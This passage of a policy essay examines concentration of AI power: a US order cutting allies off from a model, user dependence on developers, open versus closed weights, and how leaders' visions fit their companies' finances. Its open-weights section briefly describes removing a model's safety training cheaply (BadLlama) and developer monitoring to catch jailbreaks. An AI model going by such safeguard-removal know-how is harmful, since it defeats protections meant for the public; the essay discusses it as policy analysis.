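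An example with invented numbers illustrates Macron's argument. Suppose a water company can choose between an American model that is worth 10 a year while it works and a weaker local one that is worth 6. Suddenly losing the American model would cost the company 30 that year, because its defences would depend on it. If the chance of this each year is *s*, the American model is worth 10 × (1 − *s*) − 30 × *s*, which is more than 6 only when *s* is below 10%. The company should therefore choose the weaker model if it expects to lose the better one more than once in ten years.

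The United States lifted the order within three weeks, arguably correcting a mistake, but the allies had learned that one department could withdraw a shared service in an afternoon. The promise is more credible for benefits that a country can keep, such as a vaccine or repairs to its software, than for access to a model in an American datacenter.

The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers drew different lessons from the order. Konrad Rieck, of the Technical University of Berlin, wants Europe to develop and run its own models. Paul Röttger, of the Oxford Internet Institute, thinks Europe can't compete with models like Mythos 5 and should secure access through contracts tied to datacenter investments and backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping, of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, notes that Europe lacks the large datacenters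 and power generation that a serious effort would need.

Röttger's advice is especially awkward for the entente strategy because it suggests that allies would need leverage of their own to make the coalition's leader keep its word. Geiping's point makes the problem worse, because the harder it is for allies to leave, the less reason Washington has to treat them well.

### Does using a model give power over it?

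The June order also interrupted service for ordinary users, whom Altman and Zuckerberg see as the main protection against concentrated power. Someone who rents a good AI model can more easily start a business, challenge a bill or learn a language, and so has more power over their own life. But they don't control the model, since the developer keeps the weights and the computers and sets the price and terms.

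Alex Komoroske, who runs the technology company Common Tools, thinks the most important thing a company can hold is its knowledge of its users. He argues this in Cosmos Institute's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*, a reply to Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*. An assistant that remembers a person's conversations builds a file that the person cannot fully inspect or control. Komoroske fears that a company that profits from attention will use this file first to flatter people and then to steer them towards sponsored content. The danger seems greatest with services that depend on advertising, but a paid service could also use the file to keep customers from leaving.

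He accepts that the cost of AI may make a few large models unavoidable, and he wants to separate the models from the memories they keep about users. People would share the expensive computing infrastructure but own their personal information and take it with them when they changed services. This would make it much easier to leave a company that behaved badly, but it wouldn't give users any say in how the models work.

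Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, worries that the few who can afford AI models might capture all the value those models create. In his Windows on Theory post, he recalls that the personal computer freed people from the mainframes of companies like IBM because computers became small and cheap. AI models, however, have improved by becoming larger and more expensive, and he worries that concentrated power could be the "default path".

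Barak thinks people can still choose to give up some efficiency to protect their autonomy. He also distrusts the claim that safety requires central control. There were real Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy era, and the National Security Agency was pursuing real terrorists when Edward Snowden revealed the scale of its surveillance. Barak thinks the loss of freedom was not worth it in either case. This is a fair warning about how governments use fear, but the precedents are a limited guide because an engineered pandemic could kill far more people than spies or terrorists ever have.

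The usual reply to Barak and Komoroske is that competition protects users. The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation that lets them down by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining and trying to change it, which he called voice. Competition between AI companies makes exit possible. Exit worked to some extent in June, because people who lost Fable 5 could use Anthropic's older models or switch to GPT-5.5.

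But they could switch only because the order covered one company. If the Commerce Department had sent the same letter to OpenAI and Google, foreign users would have had to turn to Chinese or European models. Competition among American companies protects a user in Nairobi from any one of them, but not from the government that regulates them all. For that she needs good models from more than one country, and the better the entente strategy works, the fewer such models there will be. Amodei does not weigh this drawback against the risks of a strong Chinese AI industry, which might use its own models to spy on or influence her.

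Competition also makes it harder for companies to refuse governments. The Pentagon can avoid Anthropic's conditions by buying similar products from other companies.

Users might get a voice through their governments. Altman told the G7 leaders in June not to cede their responsibilities to "AI labs like mine", and said that the citizens of the free world should make the rules. Regulators can protect people from an electricity company they don't own by limiting its prices and stopping it from cutting off a hospital without notice. A similar law for AI would give users much of the protection they lack. But citizens of the free world would write it, and many of the people Altman wants to reach live elsewhere.

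### Open weights

Publishing its weights is the most direct way for a company to give users a model it can't take back. How much control they gain depends on whose computers they run the model on.

| How someone uses the model | Who can cut them off | Who can change the model | Who can notice misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| They rent it from the developer | The developer or its government | The developer | The developer |
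| They download the weights and rent computers | The owner of the computers or its government | The user | The owner of the computers, to some extent |
| They download the weights and own the computers | Nobody, short of seizing the machines | The user | Nobody |

An order like the one in June would not have affected an organisation in the bottom row. Nobody could raise the price it pays or change its terms, and no company would see its data. It could also adapt the model to a local language or to records that it cannot legally send abroad. This would strongly protect a foreign hospital or water company from both the developer and the US government.

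Open weights protect an organisation from suddenly losing the model it already has, but it may be stuck with an ageing model if developers stop releasing new open models. Matthias Hein, of the University of Tübingen, warned after the June order that nobody should count on companies to keep releasing them, and that Europe therefore needs several providers of its own. Meta's growing caution about openness supports his warning.

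The main argument against open weights is that anyone can remove the safeguards. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a jailbreak for Fable 5 that works for a wide range of attacks, so it doesn't rely only on the model refusing dangerous requests. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days and monitors use to detect attacks and shut them down. A company can't do this when the model runs on the attacker's own computer.

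The refusals are also easy to remove. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) undid the safety training of a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. The experiment used a small model that is now old, and newer safety methods may be harder to reverse. But the developer has to defend against every method anyone tries for as long as copies exist, and it cannot recall those copies if it later discovers a danger.

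Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that critics of open models should ask about marginal risk, meaning how much more harm people could do with an open model than they already could with closed models or a search engine. They found that research on most kinds of misuse was too thin to answer this. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, when it said that other public models could also find the flaws Fable 5 had found.

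Marginal risk is the right test, but its results become less reassuring as models improve. If the 4-to-7-month lag AISI found in hacking holds, the safeguards on a closed model give the world that long to prepare before anyone can download a similarly skilled model without safeguards. That time is valuable if defenders use it to repair software, but much less so for biology, where countries can't develop and distribute a vaccine for an unknown disease in a few months.

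A sensible rule would have developers test a model with its safeguards removed and publish the weights only if that version is safe enough. Most models would probably pass, but the strongest, which matter most for the balance of power, might not. Under this rule, open weights would protect people from losing useful tools but would leave the most powerful AI with companies and governments. They would do little to stop a coup by a group with a much stronger unreleased model. One country's rule would also not bind developers elsewhere.

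### The missing safeguards

The coalition that Amodei wants needs a law against the uses he calls illegitimate, because contractual limits apply only where a company insists on them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he asks Congress for parts of such a law, including an end to the bulk purchase of personal data. He doesn't make the American military's use of AI conditional on Congress agreeing. The court cases haven't filled the gap, because the judges decided whether the government could exclude a supplier, not whether it could use AI to watch Americans.

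Somebody must also be able to check the government's secret uses of its models. A committee of Congress or a special court could inspect records of how officials use them and require several people to approve the most dangerous uses. Amodei makes a similar suggestion about other branches of government, but gives it only one sentence. The early access that Anthropic promised in June goes to the executive, the branch he most wants others to oversee.

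Allies need a guarantee that doesn't depend on who is president. A treaty could require America to give notice and publish its reasons before cutting off a member, with immediate action allowed only in an emergency, though a determined president might ignore it. America could give allies more certainty by letting them run copies of its models on their own soil, but, as with the CIRUS reactor, it couldn't take the copies back from a government that misused them.

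The wide-access vision needs rules that protect people who depend on a company's AI, such as a right to be warned before losing service and to take their data elsewhere. Altman and Zuckerberg say much more about making AI cheap and plentiful than about what users could do if a company treated them badly. The vision also needs someone outside the companies to decide which models are too dangerous to publish, because OpenAI and Meta each have a commercial interest in the answer, as do rivals who want open models banned.

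Finally, the public would need to know what companies do with models they haven't released. Zuckerberg proposes showing unfinished models to the government, which would give officials a head start over everyone else. Davidson and his colleagues would give several independent bodies access to such models, so that a company and the officials it works with could not keep that access to themselves. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic are a small step towards this, which the company could reverse.

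## How each company's position matches the world it describes

Because these visions lack certain safeguards, readers may suspect that each executive is describing the world in which his own company would do best. The table shows how many centres of power each leader wants or expects. "Not stated" means that his main texts give no clear view on that level.

| Leader | States | Companies | Individuals | AI systems |
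|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | A coalition of democracies ahead, with China as a second centre since September 2026 | Not stated | Not stated, though everyone should share the benefits | None, because people keep governing |
| Altman, OpenAI | A US-led coalition in 2024, no dominant country in 2026 | Several, with no single winner | Many, each with a personal AGI | Very many, each slightly superhuman |
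| Zuckerberg, Meta | The United States and its allies ahead | Several, with different values | Billions, each with a superintelligence | Many, which check one another |
| Suleyman, Microsoft | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, though everyone has an assistant | None, because AI stays subordinate |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | America sets standards first, then all countries share them | Several under one regulator, or one joint laboratory | Not stated | Not stated |
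| Musk, xAI | Not stated | Not stated | As many people as possible (2015) | Many (2015) |
| Liang, DeepSeek | Not stated | Many that build on open models | Not stated | Not stated |
| Wu, Alibaba | Not stated | Five or six cloud platforms | Not stated | Not stated |

Among the leaders who mention companies, only Wu says how many would remain, and he is counting cloud platforms, not developers. Altman wants no single winner, but either three companies or 30 would satisfy him. Few companies may remain, because the strongest models cost so much to build and run. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* cites a New York Times tally of the agreements Anthropic has signed for computing power, chips and datacenters. They are worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, though some of that spending is conditional.

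The leaders say even less about who should own these companies. At Anthropic, the seven founders together hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year*. An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the share prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. If five companies with owners like these remained, the companies would form a multipolar world, but a few dozen people could make the final decisions about the strongest AI.

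### What each company stands to gain

| Company | Who pays | Models | Government and foreign money | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mostly businesses | Closed | Sells to American agencies and allies, and has Gulf state investors | Listed in November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Subscribers and businesses | Mostly closed | Sells to many governments, and has an Abu Dhabi investor | Listing planned for the first half of 2027 |
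| Meta | Advertisers | Some open, some closed | Little need for either | Listed since 2012 |
| Microsoft | Businesses and governments | Mostly closed | Governments are major customers | Listed since 1986 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's advertisers and cloud customers | Gemini closed, smaller Gemma models open | Little need for outside capital | Alphabet's Google listed in 2004 |
| xAI | Subscribers, and rivals that rent its computers | Mostly closed | Belongs to SpaceX, a large government contractor | SpaceX listed in June 2026 |
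| Alibaba | Shoppers, merchants and cloud customers | Many open, its largest closed | The Chinese state can direct it | Listed since 2014 |

Anthropic's customers pay according to how much they use Claude. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that more than 11,900 of them each brought in at least $100,000 over 12 months, and that the five largest provide about a quarter of revenue. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026), the founders also tell investors that Anthropic works with the federal government and American allies, including on intelligence collection. A company in this position would gain if Washington kept cheap Chinese models out of allied markets, stopped distillation, and required every developer to do the safety work Anthropic already does, and Amodei's policies are close to these measures.

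OpenAI has far more users than Anthropic and much larger losses. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) reports that it has 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of whom pay, and that its operating loss was about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, against $567 million at Anthropic. It was trying to raise up to $20 billion, down from the $30 billion it wanted in September. Most of Altman's essays describe a world that OpenAI would gain from, in which everyone uses AI through its service, every friendly country wants a datacenter, and investors expect demand to keep growing.

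Meta earns its money from advertising. Zuckerberg pointed out in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so publishing them cost it less than it would cost OpenAI or Anthropic. Free models could also stop those companies from charging Meta's developers high prices. Self-interest would therefore lead Meta to publish models while it sells none, and to become more careful about publishing once it has something to sell.

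Microsoft puts AI into office software, so it benefits if customers see AI as a tool that obeys them. Google can easily pay for the tests Hassabis proposes, while a new competitor might struggle to. xAI gains if its rivals stay in business and need computing power. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay xAI up to $120.5 billion on terms that extend into 2029. Alibaba can give away Qwen models and rent out the computers that run them, which fits Wu's forecast of a few giant clouds.

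### Why a good match proves little

Each vision broadly suits the company whose leader wrote it, but this would be true even if every leader were sincere. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and could design its business around what they already believed. People who think autocracies must not get powerful AI are likely to build a company that sells to democracies.

A vision that suits the company publishing it is weak evidence that the executive behind it is only selling. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of sincere executives publish such a vision, because they chose work that fits their beliefs, and that 95% of executives who only want to sell do so. A reader who starts with even odds and then sees such a vision should raise the chance that the executive is only selling from 50% to 54%.

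A costly act can reveal more. Suppose that half of sincere executives would give up substantial revenue for their vision, but only a tenth of insincere ones would. After seeing an executive do so, the same reader should put the chance that the executive is sincere at 83%. Keeping a position after it stops being profitable is informative for the same reason.

Zuckerberg built an advertising company long before he wrote about superintelligence, so he cannot have chosen the business to fit those views, as Amodei might have. His essays should therefore raise more suspicion than Amodei's when they match his company's needs, although his claims about concentrated power might still be true.

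Being sincere is also different from being right. Karpf grants that Amodei believes what he writes but still thinks that his proposals are "subject to revision if-and-when they get in Anthropic's way." Someone with an obvious financial motive can still make a sound argument. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has said that export controls help Chinese chipmakers by giving them a protected market, and independent researchers have made much the same point.

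### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers

On 4 September 2025, Anthropic, which already refused to serve customers in China, extended the ban to Chinese-controlled companies anywhere in the world. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places Anthropic does not serve. A Singaporean company that is 60% owned by a Chinese company would lose access, while one that is 40% owned could keep it unless the Chinese owner controlled it in some other way.

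Anthropic's reasons for the ban were partly about security. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and their foreign subsidiaries could pass on what they learned. Anthropic also said that these companies could distil its models and use the results to compete with American companies. The ban therefore protected Anthropic's business as well as the democratic lead.

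The exclusion also cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue, according to Amodei's February 2026 statement on the Pentagon dispute. If the loss was $300 million a year, it equalled about 6.5% of the company's 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion. The Indian Express reports that a typical group of customers spent about nine times as much by September 2026 as a year earlier. If the excluded companies' spending had grown at that rate, it would have reached $2.7 billion a year, which is about two weeks of revenue at Anthropic's reported third-quarter rate.

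The ban was a real sacrifice, though one Anthropic could afford. It is more telling because, as Chhabra told senators in December 2025, no other frontier company had such a ban, although OpenAI and Google also had reason to fear distillation. Anthropic may have acted partly because it expected goodwill from Washington in return. If so, it misjudged the Trump administration, which blacklisted the company six months after the ban.

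Anthropic's dealings with Nvidia are a clearer case. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which also depends partly on Nvidia's chips. Two weeks later Chhabra asked senators to resist exports of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, whichever company made them. In January Amodei compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic does benefit if fewer buyers compete for scarce chips, but few companies would attack an important supplier and investor so harshly just to get chips more easily.

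### Gulf money at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's deals in the Gulf conflict most directly with Altman's 2024 article, which called for a coalition of countries committed to democratic rules for AI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was among the first funders of Stargate. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the president's brother. In May 2025 OpenAI announced the Stargate cluster in Abu Dhabi, under a programme it promoted as democratic AI. Exame also lists MGX among the expected investors in the latest funding round.

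OpenAI can reasonably defend its deal with the Emirates, since the American government backed it and the Emirates might otherwise have bought Chinese technology. The deal fits Altman's aim of reaching everyone, but not his warnings about authoritarian surveillance. OpenAI could have reconciled the two by making its partner accept public, enforceable limits on surveillance, but a company that needs billions of dollars from an investor is in a weak position to insist on such limits.

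Altman's language moved in the same direction as the deals. He wrote of a democratic coalition in July 2024, OpenAI made its Gulf agreement in May 2025, and the next month he wrote that superintelligence should not be too concentrated in any country. This sequence suggests that the deals may have influenced his language, but he had already called for wide sharing in 2023, before any of them.

Anthropic has taken Gulf money too. In July 2025 WIRED published a memo in which Amodei told staff the company would seek investment from the Emirates and Qatar. He admitted this would probably enrich dictators, and said he was not happy about it. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September, and MGX helped lead another the following February.

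Amodei still opposed large AI datacenters in the Gulf, where a host government could seize them. Treating investment differently makes sense, because an investor with a small stake has little influence over what Claude does. It is also convenient, since Anthropic needed Gulf capital more than Gulf land. But Gulf rulers profit from Anthropic's success, so Amodei, the entente's best-known advocate, is making autocrats richer while trying to contain autocracies.

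### Meta's changes on open weights

Meta published the weights of its Llama 4 models in April 2025, nine months after Zuckerberg called open source the path forward. That July he warned that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model it built under Wang, but did not release the weights. In August, as Zuckerberg published his long essay against concentrated power, Meta released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer.

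Meta's choices are close to what self-interest would produce. It became more guarded as it spent heavily on a new laboratory and began to consider selling computing power to users. When it published a model again, it gained goodwill among developers while its chief executive was accusing rivals of hoarding AI. But safety could also explain much of this, because a cautious developer would close its strongest models and publish weaker ones.

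Zuckerberg still describes a world of widely held power. In 2024 he relied on open models to reach it, but by 2026 he was relying mostly on personal agents, many of which run on Meta's computers and give users less control than open models do. If Meta published its strongest model while also charging for access to it, Zuckerberg would be making a substantial sacrifice for openness.

### Nvidia, Microsoft and Google

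Nvidia sells chips to almost every AI developer, so it would gain from fewer limits on who may buy them. In May 2025 Huang called the export controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. He argued that America would stay ahead if the world's developers, including Chinese ones, built on American chips. A year later he told investors to expect nothing from China, and Nvidia then had less to lose from the controls. If he keeps opposing them as strongly, that would suggest he believes his argument, although he would still profit if the market reopened.

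Suleyman's position changed when Microsoft's contract with OpenAI changed. In April 2025 he told CNBC that it was cheaper to build models three or six months behind the leaders. That November, within weeks of Microsoft gaining the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI, he announced his superintelligence team. He may sincerely want to keep AI subordinate to people, but Microsoft has not yet had to refuse a profitable product for that reason.

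Hassabis has more to lose from his proposals, since a joint laboratory like CERN would require Google to share its lead. Google's run of releases in October and November is consistent with his support for a pause that everyone joins, but it shows that this condition requires little of Google while rivals disagree.

### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That day Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for as long as safety required, without bending to "either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports.

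The prospectus, written for investors, has a different emphasis. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core plan is recursive self-improvement, about which Amodei had urged great caution in September, and the company expects to lose to rivals without it. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic would not slow down alone. Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, notes a warning to investors that tighter Western rules could let competitors elsewhere move faster. That warning proves little, because lawyers list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, but the business plan is a more deliberate statement.

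Anthropic also has bills that do not shrink when it slows down. It expects to pay xAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing from December, or roughly $4.3 billion over a six-week delay. Most of that money is not wasted, because Anthropic can use the computers to serve customers during a delay. But with such commitments, it needs its revenue to keep growing.

By 24 November the shares had closed below their $83 offer price, according to Teleborsa's *OpenAI, IPO potrebbe slittare a fine 2027* (2026). Six days later Amodei announced the delay to the next model. That counts in his favour, because the delay could disappoint his new shareholders when the price was already falling. The delay also went further than Mowshowitz had expected from the prospectus. The founders' voting majority made it easier, since the new shareholders cannot overrule them. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its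 goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that the public must trust the founders to do the right thing, and the same majority would protect them if they abandoned the delay.

OpenAI has not yet faced this pressure. Altman told Fortune in September that it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). His November proposal to limit superintelligence may be less of a sacrifice than it appears, because an industry-wide limit would also reduce the spending that OpenAI is struggling to finance. Continuing to support the limit after investors had given him the money to go faster would be better evidence of his commitment to it. Amodei faces a similar choice in January, when Google's new models will already be on sale and Anthropic must decide whether its safety work is good enough to resume training.
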